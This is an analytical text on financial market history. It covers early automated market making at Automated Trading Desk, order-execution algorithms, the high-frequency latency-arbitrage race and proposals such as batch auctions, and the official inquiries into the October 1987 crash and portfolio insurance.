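3. **Watch the inventory.** Somebody sells it 200 shares at $20.01. If k is half a cent per 100 shares, both quotes drop by a cent, to $20.00 and $20.02. The lower offer makes a sale more likely, and the lower bid discourages further purchases. If a buyer takes the 200 shares at $20.02, the program has earned $2, plus 40 cents in rebates at Island's rates.
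4. **Cancel and repost.** Suppose instead that futures fall before anyone buys, and the estimate drops to $20.00. The program cancels its quotes and posts new ones at $19.98 and $20.00. If it sells there, it loses $2 before the rebates. If it is slow to cancel, it may buy another 200 shares at the old bid first.

ATD's real system often posted only a bid or only an offer. A later version estimated whether the price would rise, fall or stay the same, and how certain that estimate was. It posted a quote when the certainty was ordinary and paid to trade against someone else's quote when the certainty was high.

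Gerig and Michayluk offer a theoretical reason why such programs displaced people. In their model, some buyers know what a stock is worth, so a market maker adds a margin to the price to cover his losses to them. Suppose a stock will end the day 10 cents above or below its starting price, and a fifth of traders know which. A market maker who watches only that stock sells at 2 cents above the starting price. A program also watches a second stock, which moves the same way 90 percent of the time. By their formula, it charges about 3.5 cents above the starting price if somebody is also buying the second stock, and only 0.4 cents if somebody is selling it. The human therefore makes the sale only when 2 cents is too low, so he has to raise his price. Gerig and Michayluk concede that human market makers also watch related stocks, so the model exaggerates the gap. But it shows that a program could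 win business through better information, with no advantage in speed.

An error in the inventory term also brought ATD close to disaster. While the firm was trying to cut its delays, a young programmer accidentally swapped a plus sign and a minus sign in the code that handled holdings, which in the equations above amounts to bidding more for each share already held. The program's position "doubled and redoubled", Whitcomb recalled, and the programmer took 52 seconds to realise and press the stop button. The firm lost $3 million. ATD had removed controls that would have stopped the program earlier because they took time to run, which fits the speed account well. The firm knew the danger, because it had suffered a nearly crippling loss in the late 1980s when a flaw in Instinet's system let what Whitcomb thought was a simulator make real trades.

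### Splitting a large order by rule

ATD's original product was an execution algorithm. In the 1980s Whitcomb proposed that Instinet offer such programs to its clients, but Instinet did not take up the idea. He then approached investment managers, who said they would be interested in being his second customer. This is one of the few recorded signs that anyone wanted evidence before letting a program make decisions, and the account is Whitcomb's own. ATD may have automated its own trading first because that required only a backer willing to risk the money.

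The common execution algorithms are simple to describe. Suppose the pension fund wants to buy its 500,000 shares in one day, and the stock usually trades 10 million shares a day.

**Equal slices over time.** The program buys about 38,500 shares in each of 13 half-hours. It needs no market data, but it doesn't adjust for how busy the market is. If 1.5 million shares trade in the first half-hour and 500,000 in a lunchtime half-hour, the fund's buying is under 3 percent of trading in the morning and nearly 8 percent at lunch, when it is more likely to push up the price.

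**Slices in line with expected volume.** The program spreads the order over the day in the same pattern as trading on recent days. If the first half-hour usually has 15 percent of the day's volume, it buys 75,000 shares then, and it buys 25,000 in a lunchtime half-hour that usually has 5 percent. The fund's purchases stay at about 5 percent of market volume throughout, provided that today's trading resembles that of recent days.

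Some programs trade a fixed share of current volume. A program buying 5 percent counts the shares that have traded, multiplies by 5 percent, subtracts what it has already bought and sends an order for the difference. Then it repeats the calculation. If only 6 million shares trade that day, it buys 300,000. If 4 million trade in one hour, it buys 200,000 in that hour, whatever the price. This is dangerous for a seller in a falling market, because other traders' reactions to its sales add to the volume and so enlarge its next order. The program that sold futures on 6 May 2010 followed a rule of this type.

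Commercial versions add price limits and vary the timing, because a trader who notices orders of the same size arriving at regular intervals can buy ahead of them. Smith attributes the growth of dark pools, private venues that hide orders, to large investors wanting to avoid this.

These algorithms also made large orders easier to check. The fund can compare its average price with the volume-weighted average for all trades that day. If it paid $20.06 and the day's average was $20.04, the difference cost $10,000. The comparison is flawed because the fund's own purchases helped raise the day's average.

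### High-frequency trading's share of volume

The consultancy TABB Group estimated that high-frequency trading rose from 21 percent of US share trading in 2005 to 61 percent in 2009, figures that Gerig and Michayluk cite. Such estimates are rough. MacKenzie notes that public data do not show which firm placed an order, so researchers often rely on proxies such as the number of electronic messages. The estimates also depend on how trades are counted. If 61 of every 100 trades had a high-frequency firm on at least one side, such firms could have done as little as 30.5 percent of all buying and selling.

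The 2009 figure is too old to describe 2025 or 2026. Any current percentage would still depend on which traders count as high-frequency and on whether a trade counts when only one side of it is high-frequency.

### The case for cost and regulation

ATD's first experiments are the best evidence that cost held automation back, because its program could predict prices from the start but lost money after commissions. In September 1989 it earned about 2.5 cents a share on Instinet, where commissions were about 4.5 cents. In April and May 1990 it traded 3.2 million shares in New York and earned 1.9 cents a share before commissions. ATD had negotiated a special rate of 3 cents, when members of the exchange usually charged nearly 7, but it still lost about $35,000. The trading became profitable after the investment bank that handled the orders offered to charge only its own costs, about 1.4 cents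 a share, in return for roughly three-quarters of the profit.

When ATD's high-frequency profits shrank, the firm survived by becoming a wholesaler for small investors' orders. An employee told MacKenzie that the firm had hundreds of milliseconds to respond, a long time by the standards of high-frequency trading. Automation was profitable there because it was cheap. Citigroup wanted this business when it bought ATD for $680 million in 2007.

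Who could use cheap programs depended on regulation. Bandits could trade against dealers because the SEC had made SOES quotes binding, and Island's prices reached the public because of the order-handling rules. A comparison with US government bonds supports this. MacKenzie and Pardo-Guerra observed in 2014 that these were probably the most heavily traded securities in the world, yet a small group of official dealers still dominated the trading. If heavy trading were enough to create open electronic markets, bonds should have had them early. They suggest that the bond market lacked a revolt like the bandits', and that the government relied on its dealers to buy new debt.

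There is a serious objection to explaining these changes by cost and regulation. In 1994, before Island existed, the economist Lawrence Glosten argued on theoretical grounds that an open electronic order book was the only stable arrangement among those he considered. If he was right, regulation affected when such books took over more than whether they did. Speed also decided which of the new venues prospered once the rules had let them in, as Archipelago found when its customers complained. Cost and regulation explain well why outsiders could automate quoting in the 1990s, but less well why they then spent so much on saving milliseconds.

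Much of this history rests on interviews. MacKenzie had conducted 65 with people from high-frequency firms by 2016, and a Cato Institute review puts the total for his later book, *Trading at the Speed of Light*, at 337. He warns that interviewees may flatter their firms and forget details. Whitcomb told Fortune (2014) that ATD was "the first of the high frequency trading firms", but MacKenzie writes only that it was one of the earliest. The four people MacKenzie interviewed about ATD had all worked there, so their accounts are a poor guide to what dealers and specialists thought they were protecting. The histories also disagree on some dates. MacKenzie puts the start of SOES in 1982, while his article with Pardo-Guerra puts it in 1984.

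The commission figures are better supported because they come from letters Whitcomb wrote to ATD's shareholders in 1989 and 1990. Most of those shareholders were friends, relatives or employees, and he told them plainly that the firm was losing money. Whitcomb's memory is the only source for the $3 million error, though a founder has little reason to invent a story in which his firm removed its own safeguards.

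## Models and message records: why whoever quotes prices has to be fast

A market maker who posts a price makes an offer that anyone can accept until he withdraws it. When news changes what the share is worth, the offer is out of date, and the first trader to react can profit at the market maker's expense. Traders call this "sniping" or "picking off" a quote, and economists call it latency arbitrage.

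Suppose a fund holds all the stocks in an index, and its own shares trade on an exchange in New Jersey. Futures on the index trade near Chicago. The index stands at 5,000, and one fund share is worth a tenth of that, or $500. A market maker bids $499.99 and offers 1,000 shares at $500.01. Then the futures rise by one point, so a fund share is now worth $500.10. A trader whose order reaches New Jersey before the market maker cancels buys the 1,000 shares for nine cents less than they are worth. The trader gains $90, and the market maker loses the same amount. At a profit of one cent a share, the market maker has to sell another 9,000 shares to ordinary investors to earn it back.

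The SOES bandits of the 1980s and 1990s did this by hand. It requires no secret information, because everyone could see the futures price.

### Why competition does not end the race

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argued in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that competition cannot use up this easy profit, because an exchange's computer handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. Even if several firms learn the news at the same instant and own identical equipment, the computer processes one message first, and its sender gets the $90.

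A simplified version of their model shows where the money comes from. Four equally fast firms follow the fund. One, the market maker, posts the quotes above, and the other three wait to snipe them. 90 times an hour, investors trade 1,000 shares with the market maker and pay it one cent a share, or $900 an hour. Ten times an hour, public news moves the fund's value by ten cents. All four firms then send a message, three to trade and one to cancel, and each has a one-in-four chance of being first.

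The market maker escapes a quarter of the time. He loses $90 on the other 7.5 jumps, or $675, and keeps $225 of the investors' $900. Each of the other firms wins 2.5 races an hour, which also comes to $225. Nobody gains by changing places, so the spread stays where it is. The condition that holds it there is:

investor trades per hour × half the spread = jumps per hour × (size of jump − half the spread)

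In this case, 90 × 1 cent = 10 × 9 cents, regardless of how many firms there are or how fast they are. With ten firms instead of four, each would earn $90 an hour instead of $225, but investors would still pay $900. If one of the four firms bought a faster connection, it would win every race until the others bought one too. The odds would then be the same as before, but all four would have paid for the connection. Firms can keep spending this way until the cost uses up their winnings, so the investors' money ends up paying for equipment.

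Budish and his co-authors proposed that exchanges replace continuous trading with auctions at short fixed intervals, for example every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect all the orders that arrived in an interval and fill them at a single price. In the example, the market maker would usually have time to cancel before the next auction. If he did not, the three other firms would all bid for his 1,000 shares in the same auction. Arriving first would not help them, so they would have to outbid one another. That would push the price from $500.01 to nearly $500.10, and the market maker would lose almost nothing. A firm one millisecond faster than its rivals would have an advantage only if the news broke in the last hundredth of the interval.

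Auctions would not protect market makers from traders with private information. If only an informed trader knew about five of the ten hourly jumps, the market maker would still have to charge investors for those five. By the same equation, auctions would then cut the spread in the example from two cents to about one.

### Chicago and New Jersey

The example is based on S&P 500 futures, which trade on a computer in Aurora, Illinois, and SPY, a heavily traded fund that tracks the same index and trades in New Jersey. The two prices move together over minutes but not over a few thousandths of a second, because one moves before the other has followed. Budish and his co-authors found that competition had raised the speed a firm needed to profit from these gaps without making the gaps smaller or rarer. They valued this one trade at about $75 million a year.

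Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest (2013), in *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York*, measured how quickly trading in New Jersey responded to changes in the Chicago futures price. They examined the milliseconds after each rise and fall on 558 trading days. A typical day had about 10,000 rises. On one day shown in detail, the response peaked in the seventh millisecond. After a price rise, traders removed about 400 SPY shares from the offers on NASDAQ and added about 400 to the bids. Roughly a fifth of all trading in SPY was a direct response to a change in the futures price.

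In April 2010 the fastest route was a fibre-optic cable, and share prices responded 7.25 to 7.95 milliseconds after the futures moved. That summer Spread Networks opened a straighter cable, at a reported cost of $300 million, and cut the delay to about 6.65 milliseconds. Firms then turned to microwave towers, because a signal travels faster through air than through glass. By 2012 at least 15 microwave networks had licences, with estimated delays of 4.2 to 5.2 milliseconds, compared with a minimum of 3.93 milliseconds at the speed of light.

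Laughlin and his co-authors estimate that these improvements cost more than $500 million, including five years of operation. The $75 million trade would take almost seven years to earn that back, though the same links served many other trades. The improvements saved about three thousandths of a second, which would make no noticeable difference to a pension fund, so they were worth the money only to a firm whose rivals might make the same investment first.

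They also found that some reactions in New Jersey came sooner than light could have carried the news, and suggest that programs had begun to predict the futures price or that some firms were sending orders in both places at once. With little left to gain on the route, firms also competed for millionths of a second inside the exchanges' data centres.

### The London message records

Public trading data show who won a race but not who lost it, because they leave out orders that arrive too late to buy and requests to cancel quotes that have already traded. But the exchange sends each loser a message reporting the failure, and Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used these messages to count races in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*. Britain's financial regulator, where two of the three researchers worked, used its legal powers to obtain every message to and from the London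 Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015, a total of 2.2 billion messages.

The study counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade against or cancel quotes in the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The messages also had to be too close together for the second sender to have been reacting to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second) to process a message and announce the result, and the fastest firms needed another 29 microseconds to respond. Two messages less than about 180 microseconds apart were therefore probably responses to the same earlier news.

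| | 100 largest companies | Next 250 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Races per share per day | 537 | 70 |
| Share of trading volume in races | 22% | 17% |
| Average value of a race | £1.95 | £1.55 |
| Estimated fall in trading costs without races | 19% | 11% |

Shares in each of the largest companies had about one race a minute. If messages had arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have fallen within even 500 microseconds of each other. The winner most often beat the first loser by five to ten microseconds. The races in one large company's shares took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day. In about 4 percent of races, the first message to reach the exchange lost because small random delays inside the exchange's system let a later one overtake it.

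Aquilina and his co-authors estimated that the races cost other traders about half a basis point, or £53,400 on every £1 billion traded outside races. At that rate, the pension fund would pay about $530 on its $10 million purchase, and the investor with 100 shares would pay 11 cents. The researchers estimated the annual total at about £60 million in Britain and extrapolated that to about $5 billion in share markets worldwide. Using other definitions of a race, they got worldwide totals of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

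The counts of races are stronger evidence than the estimates of cost. The researchers did not observe a market without races, so they estimated the saving by dividing the profits from races by the spread that investors paid outside them. That estimate is right only if market makers would pass on everything they stopped losing. The data also come from one exchange in 2015, and Budish helped to write both the theory and the test of it. Still, the failed messages exist whichever theory is right. They are hard to reconcile with an industry lobbyist's claim, quoted in the paper, that widespread latency arbitrage was "a myth", though an individual saver has little reason to worry about 11 cents.

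The London records give only limited support to the idea that speed protects a market maker. Six firms won 82 percent of the races, mostly by trading against other firms' quotes. Firms outside the six supplied 58 percent of the quotes that traded in races, but they tried to cancel in only about 8 percent of the races that touched their quotes, compared with 35 percent for the top six. When a race hit a quote, though, the fastest firms lost 1.7 basis points on average, only slightly less than the 1.9 lost by the rest. The fast firms benefited mainly from being able to snipe as well.

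About 86 percent of the slower firms' attempts to cancel came within three milliseconds of the start of the race, too fast for a person typing. Aquilina and his co-authors guess that these firms rarely tried to cancel because they already knew their quote had traded, and that they could treat an average loss of half a price step as a cost of doing business.

### Objections to the auctions

Angel (2014), in *When Finance Meets Physics*, doubted that the race was new or unfair. Brokers had rented offices close to exchanges for centuries so that their runners would arrive first. He argued that if regulators stopped firms from putting computers inside an exchange's data centre, the firms would rent space next door. He agreed that society gained little from saving another microsecond, but thought it was unclear whether slowing the race would do more good than harm. Angel sat on the board of a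 company that ran two exchanges, and he wrote before the London data was available.

A more direct objection is that auctions delay prices, because nobody trades between auctions and prices can't reflect news until the next one. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), a survey of market design, cites a model by Du and Zhu (2017) in which the best interval between auctions depends on how news arrives. In the model, auctions should match the schedule of scheduled news but be far more frequent than news that arrives at random, as most news does. The delay is a strong objection to hourly auctions but a much weaker one to auctions every tenth of a second, where an order waits a twentieth of a second on average.

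In Aldridge's simulation, total benefit to traders was 52 percent higher on continuous exchanges than in auctions, partly because auctions made impatient traders wait. That result depends on how much waiting harms traders, and a fund that spreads its purchase over a day would hardly care about a delay of a twentieth of a second.

Taiwan's stock exchange provides evidence from a real market, because it ran on auctions for years. Between 2010 and 2014 it shortened the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to 5, and in 2020 it switched to continuous trading. Aldridge reports that Lee and colleagues (2026) found that after the switch, prices became more accurate and trading easier in small and medium-sized companies, with little change in accuracy for the largest. But faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more. The auctions Taiwan replaced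 were at least fifty times slower than the ones Budish and his co-authors suggested, so the comparison is better evidence about the drawbacks of waiting seconds than of waiting a tenth of a second.

European exchanges also run periodic auctions, but alongside continuous trading. The European securities regulator found in 2019 that 99.9 percent of the orders in these auctions took their prices from other markets. We therefore cannot tell from them whether a market that relied on auctions would set good prices.

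In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim separately argued that auctions would make markets more stable. They said that continuous trading is based on the assumption that computers are infinitely fast, and that auctions would give computers time to catch up. They also expected auctions to lead market makers to offer more shares at each price, which would make small sudden crashes less likely.

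### Deliberate delays

An exchange can also try to slow the race without giving up continuous trading. IEX, an American exchange, holds every incoming order for 350 microseconds. That is more than four times the average margin between winner and loser in London, but it does not change who wins. If a sniper's order and the market maker's cancellation are both held that long, the one that arrived first still leaves first.

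IEX's delay of about a third of a millisecond helps when the exchange itself keeps a quote up to date. For example, a fund can ask IEX to keep its bid at the midpoint of prices elsewhere. If those prices fall, IEX can lower the bid while the sniper's order is still waiting. Light travels about 105 kilometres during the delay, so price changes at nearby data centres can reach IEX in time. The delay is too short to protect against snipers acting on news from Chicago, because a sniper with a 4.2-millisecond microwave link has a lead of nearly 2.5 milliseconds over anyone who relies on the 6.65-millisecond cable.

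Some exchanges have proposed delaying orders that trade against quotes, but not cancellations, which would give market makers a head start. Angel describes a proposal by the economist Larry Harris for exchanges to delay each order by a small random time, so that being slightly faster no longer guaranteed a win. London's system already did this by accident in 4 percent of races, and firms kept racing. To discourage racing, the random delays would have to be much larger than the speed differences between firms. A firm might also send the same order many times to improve its odds, although Aquilina and his co-authors saw no sign of this in London.

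Taiwan's auctions show that an exchange can limit speed through its rules if it controls the trading. A single American exchange has less power, because the same shares trade on more than a dozen others, where a sniper can still trade against outdated quotes.

### Whether one firm can keep a person in charge

If the market maker among the four firms is a person who never cancels in time, he loses all ten races each hour, and the $900 he loses equals what investors pay him. Aquilina and his co-authors derive the general result that a slow firm breaks even at the spread fast firms are content to quote. But breaking even leaves nothing for his wages. If he costs his firm $200,000 a year, he has to earn about $122 for every hour the market is open, while a program in his place would keep $225 an hour.

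He cannot solve this by raising his price. If he offered shares at $500.02 while a program offered them at $500.01, investors would buy from the program. He would sell mainly to snipers, after news had made his offer too cheap. A firm that wanted a person to approve each quote change would therefore have to accept losses, move to a quieter market or stop quoting. If all its rivals also used people, the race would run at human speed and the firm could afford to keep him. Aldridge describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm invests in speed because it expects to be picked off if it does not.

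Safety checks are under the same pressure to be fast. When the usual winning margin is five to ten microseconds, a check that takes ten can turn a win into a loss. This helps explain why Automated Trading Desk removed the controls that might have stopped its $3 million error sooner. But a check that delays every firm equally doesn't change who wins. The London exchange ran risk checks on all incoming orders in its own system, after the point where the researchers timed the finish. A regulator or an exchange can thus require a precaution that would leave a firm too slow to compete if it adopted it alone.

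### Where the model explains less

The model describes a market in which anyone can trade against a quote instantly. In 1990, however, New York's specialists could delay an electronic order, which gave them time to notice that their price was out of date. The binding-quote rule for SOES took similar protection away from NASDAQ dealers, and the trade-through rule later weakened it in New York. Competition over speed explains why people could not keep quoting under the new rules, but the rules came first. The rules also multiplied the races, because a price change on one exchange makes quotes for the same share outdated on all the others.

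The model also does not explain why machines began carrying orders in the 1970s. A customer's market order takes a price that someone else has posted, so it cannot become an outdated quote. A delay might cost the customer money if the price moved, but it might equally save money, and nobody was racing to trade against the order. Traders can snipe a limit order, because it stays on the book like a market maker's quote. But DOT delivered both kinds of order to a specialist, who still controlled the speed of trading.

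The order in which exchanges automated their shares also fits the model badly. In London the pressure was strongest in the busiest shares, while a quarter of the 250 smaller companies had almost no races. If the race had driven the earlier automation, exchanges should have started with their busiest shares, but Toronto, Tokyo and Paris started with less busy ones.

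## Official inquiries into the crash of October 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by 22.6 percent, compared with 12.8 percent on the worst day of the 1929 crash. People still set almost every share price in New York, so competition between machines for speed had little to do with the fall. But some of the largest sellers were following a formula, and a computer system sent many of their orders to the trading floor.

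Several official bodies investigated the crash. The best known was the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), often called the Brady commission after its chairman, which had 60 days to investigate. It blamed much of the severity of the fall on portfolio insurance, a strategy that aims to limit a portfolio's loss by selling stocks or stock futures as prices fall. The bodies responsible for the futures markets disagreed with that conclusion.

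### What portfolio insurance required

Suppose a pension fund has $100 million and wants never to have less than $90 million. The $10 million above this floor is its cushion. A simple form of portfolio insurance holds stocks worth a fixed multiple of the cushion, say five, and keeps the rest in safe government debt:

stocks held = 5 × (value of the portfolio − floor)

The fund starts with $50 million in stocks. If stocks fall by 10 percent, it loses $5 million. It now has $95 million, of which $45 million is in stocks, and its cushion has halved to $5 million. The formula allows only $25 million in stocks, so the fund has to sell $20 million. If the remaining stocks then fall by another 10 percent, the cushion shrinks to $2.5 million and the fund sells $10 million more. If prices rise instead, the fund buys stocks.

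The rule does not depend on why prices fell or whether stocks have become cheap. It also works only if the fund can sell as prices fall. If the fund had been unable to trade on 19 October and its stocks had fallen as far as the Dow, it would have lost $11.3 million and finished $1.3 million below its floor.

Most programs in 1987 instead copied a put option, which gives a fund the right to sell and so limits its losses. Advisers used the mathematics of option pricing to find a mix of stocks and cash that would gain and lose roughly as much as stocks and a put option together, and they changed the mix as prices moved. The trades were much like those in the example. According to the Task Force, a typical model required a fund to sell stocks worth more than 20 percent of its portfolio after a 10 percent fall.

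Most advisers sold stock-index futures rather than stocks because futures were quicker and cheaper to trade. Some advisers had no authority to trade their clients' stocks. The main contract, traded at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, tracked the Standard and Poor's (S&P) 500 index and was worth $500 times its value. With the index at 260, one contract represented $130,000 of stock, and the fund's $20 million sale came to about 154 contracts.

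The market could easily absorb 154 contracts. But by October advisers were running such programs on $60 billion to $90 billion of stocks, an amount that had grown more than fourfold during 1987. Twenty percent of the lower figure is $12 billion, or about 92,000 contracts at the same price. The whole S&P 500 futures market traded about 110,000 contracts on 14 October. The Task Force said insurers had relied on an "illusion of liquidity". Liquidity is the ease with which an investor can trade without moving the price much. Each adviser had assumed there would be enough of it, but they would all need it at the same time.

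A week before the crash, a *Wall Street Journal* article reported critics' fears that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks" (quoted in Carlson, 2007, *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a Federal Reserve study). No exchange or regulator had capped total selling under portfolio insurance, and a limit on the size of one order, or on one firm's sales, would not have done so.

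### How the selling reached New York

Index arbitrage linked the futures market in Chicago to the stock market in New York. An arbitrageur buys whichever is cheaper, the futures or the underlying stocks, and sells the other. Suppose the index is at 260 and selling by portfolio insurers has pushed the futures down to 255. The arbitrageur buys a contract at $127,500 and sells $130,000 worth of the 500 stocks. The two prices must be equal when the contract expires, so he keeps the $2,500 difference, less costs, whatever the market does before then.

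When an index arbitrageur buys futures and sells stocks, his purchase supports the futures price and his sale pushes stock prices down. A portfolio insurer's sale of futures in Chicago could therefore lead an arbitrageur with no view on the market to sell stocks in New York. The arbitrageur needed to sell hundreds of stocks at almost the same moment, and the list feature of DOT, the New York exchange's order-routing system, let him do that with one instruction.

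A rule on short selling (selling borrowed shares) limited arbitrage between the stock and futures markets. Traders could sell short only at a price above the last different price, which was hard to find in a falling market, so only those who already owned the shares could easily do the arbitrage. Miller, Hawke and colleagues (1988), in *Final Report of the Committee of Inquiry*, criticised the rule for weakening the link between the two markets just when futures traders needed help absorbing sales. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange had appointed the committee, made up of three finance professors and a lawyer, to examine the exchange's part in the crash.

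### 14 to 20 October

On Wednesday 14 October the government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than investors had expected, and interest rates rose. Investors also learned that morning of a bill in Congress to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers, and shares in likely takeover targets fell. The Dow lost 95 points on Wednesday, 57 on Thursday and 108 on Friday. In the futures market, portfolio insurers sold the equivalent of about $530 million of stock on Wednesday, $965 million on Thursday and $2.1 billion on Friday.

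By Friday evening, portfolio insurers' formulas required at least $12 billion of sales, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell 70 percent of its remaining stocks. Other professional traders could estimate the backlog and had begun selling ahead of it.

On Monday, brokers had loaded almost $500 million of sell orders into DOT before the market opened. Specialists delayed opening many stocks because there were so many sellers. Carlson notes that at 10:00, stocks making up 30 percent of the S&P index had still not traded. The published index used Friday's prices for them, so the futures, which were trading, looked far cheaper than the stocks. Arbitrageurs sold stocks because of this gap, and many put off buying futures because they expected lower prices. When the stocks finally opened, the gap turned out to be largely illusory, and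 the arbitrageurs had sold for much less than they expected. From about 10:50 they rushed to buy futures, and prices rose for an hour.

Then the insurers resumed selling. Between 11:40 and 14:00 they sold about 10,000 contracts, equivalent to $1.3 billion of stock, and about $900 million of stock directly. The Dow fell from 2,140 to 1,950 in that time. One institution sold 13 baskets of stock during the day, each worth just under $100 million.

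By then DOT was running so late that arbitrageurs could not know what price their stocks would fetch and could no longer lock in a profit. According to the Task Force's summary, the system ceased to be useful for arbitrage after midday, but its detailed account puts the slowdown at about 14:00. Without arbitrageurs to buy futures, the futures price fell far below the value of the stocks. Stocks now looked expensive by comparison, which discouraged people from buying them. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter and closed at 1,738. The futures finished 29 percent down.

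The Task Force's figures for Monday show how few institutions did much of the selling:

| Sellers on 19 October | Value sold | Total traded in that market |
|---|---|---|
| Three portfolio insurers, in stocks | just under $2 billion | $21 billion |
| All portfolio insurers, in futures | $4 billion, of which three sold $2.8 billion | almost $20 billion |
| Index arbitrageurs, in stocks | $1.7 billion | $21 billion |
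| A few mutual funds, in stocks | $900 million | $21 billion |

On Tuesday the New York exchange barred its members from using DOT for index arbitrage on their own account. The Dow rose almost 200 points in the first hour, then fell back. The futures dropped 27 percent between 10:00 and 12:15, to a level that implied a Dow of about 1,400, while the actual Dow was above 1,700. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended trading at 12:15. The Dow rose about 125 points in the next 45 minutes, lost almost 100 in the half hour after futures trading resumed, and recovered after large companies announced that they would buy back their own shares. It closed up 102 points.

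### The formula, the machine and the people

It is tempting to call all this computer selling, but the computers made fewer of the decisions than that suggests.

A formula set how much an insured fund should sell, but people chose when to run it and whether to follow it. Some ran it only after the close, so their trades were always based on the previous day's prices. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, surveyed large traders for its *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988) and found that many firms using portfolio insurance had abandoned their formulas or sold less than required. The Task Force estimated that the formulas required $20 billion to $30 billion of sales in those few days. On Monday insurers sold about $6 billion in the two markets together. Their restraint kept a great deal of selling off the market,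 but it also left a backlog that other traders could sell ahead of.

DOT carried orders without choosing their size or price. Program orders worth about $4 billion went through it on Monday, almost a fifth of all sales on the exchange. The exchange had planned for days of 500 million shares, but 604 million traded that day. Customers entered orders for 396 million shares into DOT, and the mechanical printers fell behind at some of the busiest trading posts. Investors waited an hour or more for reports and did not know whether their limit orders had traded. Institutions' basket orders and small investors' orders went through the same printers. The Task Force suggested considering priority for public customers when orders were badly out of balance.

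Human specialists set the prices. Together they bought about $486 million of stock on Monday, but 30 percent of a sample of specialists in large stocks were net sellers. In another sample of 31 stocks, the Task Force judged that specialists had generally traded against the direction of the market in 18 stocks on Monday and with it in eight. On Tuesday it counted 12 of each. Specialists also made large errors of judgement. On Tuesday they opened four of 50 large stocks at prices more than 25 percent above Monday's close, and by 11:30 those stocks had lost more than half of the gain. An electronic system that filled orders at displayed prices could have produced such errors too, but specialists were supposed to prevent them.

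On NASDAQ, some dealers stopped answering their telephones. Others could not keep up with the calls, many of which were about orders that machines would normally have filled. The Task Force could not work out how many dealers had deliberately stopped trading.

SOES, NASDAQ's small-order system, failed in two ways. Dealers could withdraw from it, and of the 50 largest, four did not take part on Monday and 18 did not on Tuesday. It also stopped automatically whenever the highest bid for a stock equalled or exceeded the lowest offer. This safeguard limited dealers' losses on outdated quotes, but it kept the automatic systems from trading each of the 50 leading stocks for an average of 43 percent of the day on Monday and 53 percent on Tuesday. Customers who wanted to sell had no dependable alternative.

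Phone calls also helped the firms involved survive. Traders who lost money on futures had to pay in cash the next morning, and many of their brokers borrowed the money from banks. Officials of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York called senior bankers to ask them to keep lending. Carlson cites press reports that after one such call, Citicorp's lending to securities firms rose to $1.4 billion on Tuesday, from its usual $200 million to $400 million.

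### What the inquiries disputed

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms concluded that bad news started the decline and that "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" by portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds made it worse, as did traders who sold ahead of them. It said this selling passed through arbitrage, but that arbitrage was not the primary cause of the decline. It considered stocks, futures and options to be one market, which broke down most badly when its parts became disconnected.

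In the more dramatic "cascade" theory, insurers sell futures, arbitrageurs sell stocks, and the fall in stocks makes insurers sell more futures, repeating the cycle. The CFTC's staff tested this theory against a survey of when trades took place, and it did not fit well. Insurers sold throughout Monday, but their heaviest selling did not come when futures were weakest. Arbitrage fell off sharply after 14:00, before the worst of the decline. Prices also fell on later days without arbitrage, such as 26 October, when the Dow lost 157 points and firms reported no arbitrage trades.

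This evidence weakens the cascade theory more than it does the Task Force's account, which also put the worst of the fall after arbitrage had slowed. Miller and colleagues agreed with the Task Force that the markets were most chaotic when the link between them was broken, but disagreed with it mainly over how much the insurers' selling mattered.

Part of that disagreement comes from comparing the insurers' sales with different totals. Their $6 billion equals about 29 percent of the value of stock that traded in New York on Monday, but only about 15 percent of the $41 billion that traded in New York and Chicago combined. Their futures sales made up more than 40 percent of futures volume, excluding market makers' own trades. In a separate report, the SEC's staff pointed to three ten-minute periods in which insurance and arbitrage together exceeded 60 percent of trading in the S&P stocks. Miller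 and colleagues replied that since trades are recorded one at a time, the share must have approached 100 percent in some shorter interval. The reply is a fair warning against picking out the worst moments, but it does not address the SEC staff's worry that selling in bursts does more damage because buyers need time to respond.

Miller's committee also asked Mark Rzepczynski, an economist at the exchange, to test the connection statistically. He divided 16, 19 and 20 October into 15-minute intervals and compared price changes with net sales by pension funds and trusts, his measure of portfolio insurance. He found no statistically significant link, either within the same interval or in later ones.

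The test could easily have missed a real effect, since it used only about 80 intervals. An insurer who sold steadily all day might push prices down over several hours without any 15-minute period standing out, and traders who sold ahead of the insurers would have moved prices before the insurers acted. A positive result would also have been hard to interpret. The rule makes insurers sell after prices fall, so the falls could have caused the sales, the sales could have caused the falls, or both. Rzepczynski wrote that his tests might not prove that portfolio insurance had no effect.

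Price movements after the crash give a better clue to its cause. If mechanical selling had pushed prices below what investors thought stocks were worth, prices should have risen again once it stopped. The Dow fell 769 points from 13 to 19 October, and by the end of 1987 it had regained between a fifth and a third of that loss, settling between 1,900 and 2,000. The CFTC's staff took the lack of a full recovery as evidence that investors had changed their minds about stocks. But a crash can itself change investors' minds, by frightening them or making them expect a recession, so a lasting fall does not show that they had good reasons to sell in the first place.

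Miller and colleagues also pointed out that stock markets in many countries fell as far as New York without portfolio insurance or index futures. The economist Richard Roll compared national markets and found that all the major ones fell heavily that month. A fall of this size therefore did not require portfolio insurance, though New York might have fallen less without it. Markets also influenced one another. London was down 10 percent by midday on 19 October, before New York opened, but a storm had kept it closed on Friday, so its investors were catching up with two days of American news. One American mutual fund group sold almost $90 million of stock in London to get ahead of the selling in New York. Tokyo's worst fall, of more than 13 percent, came after New York's.

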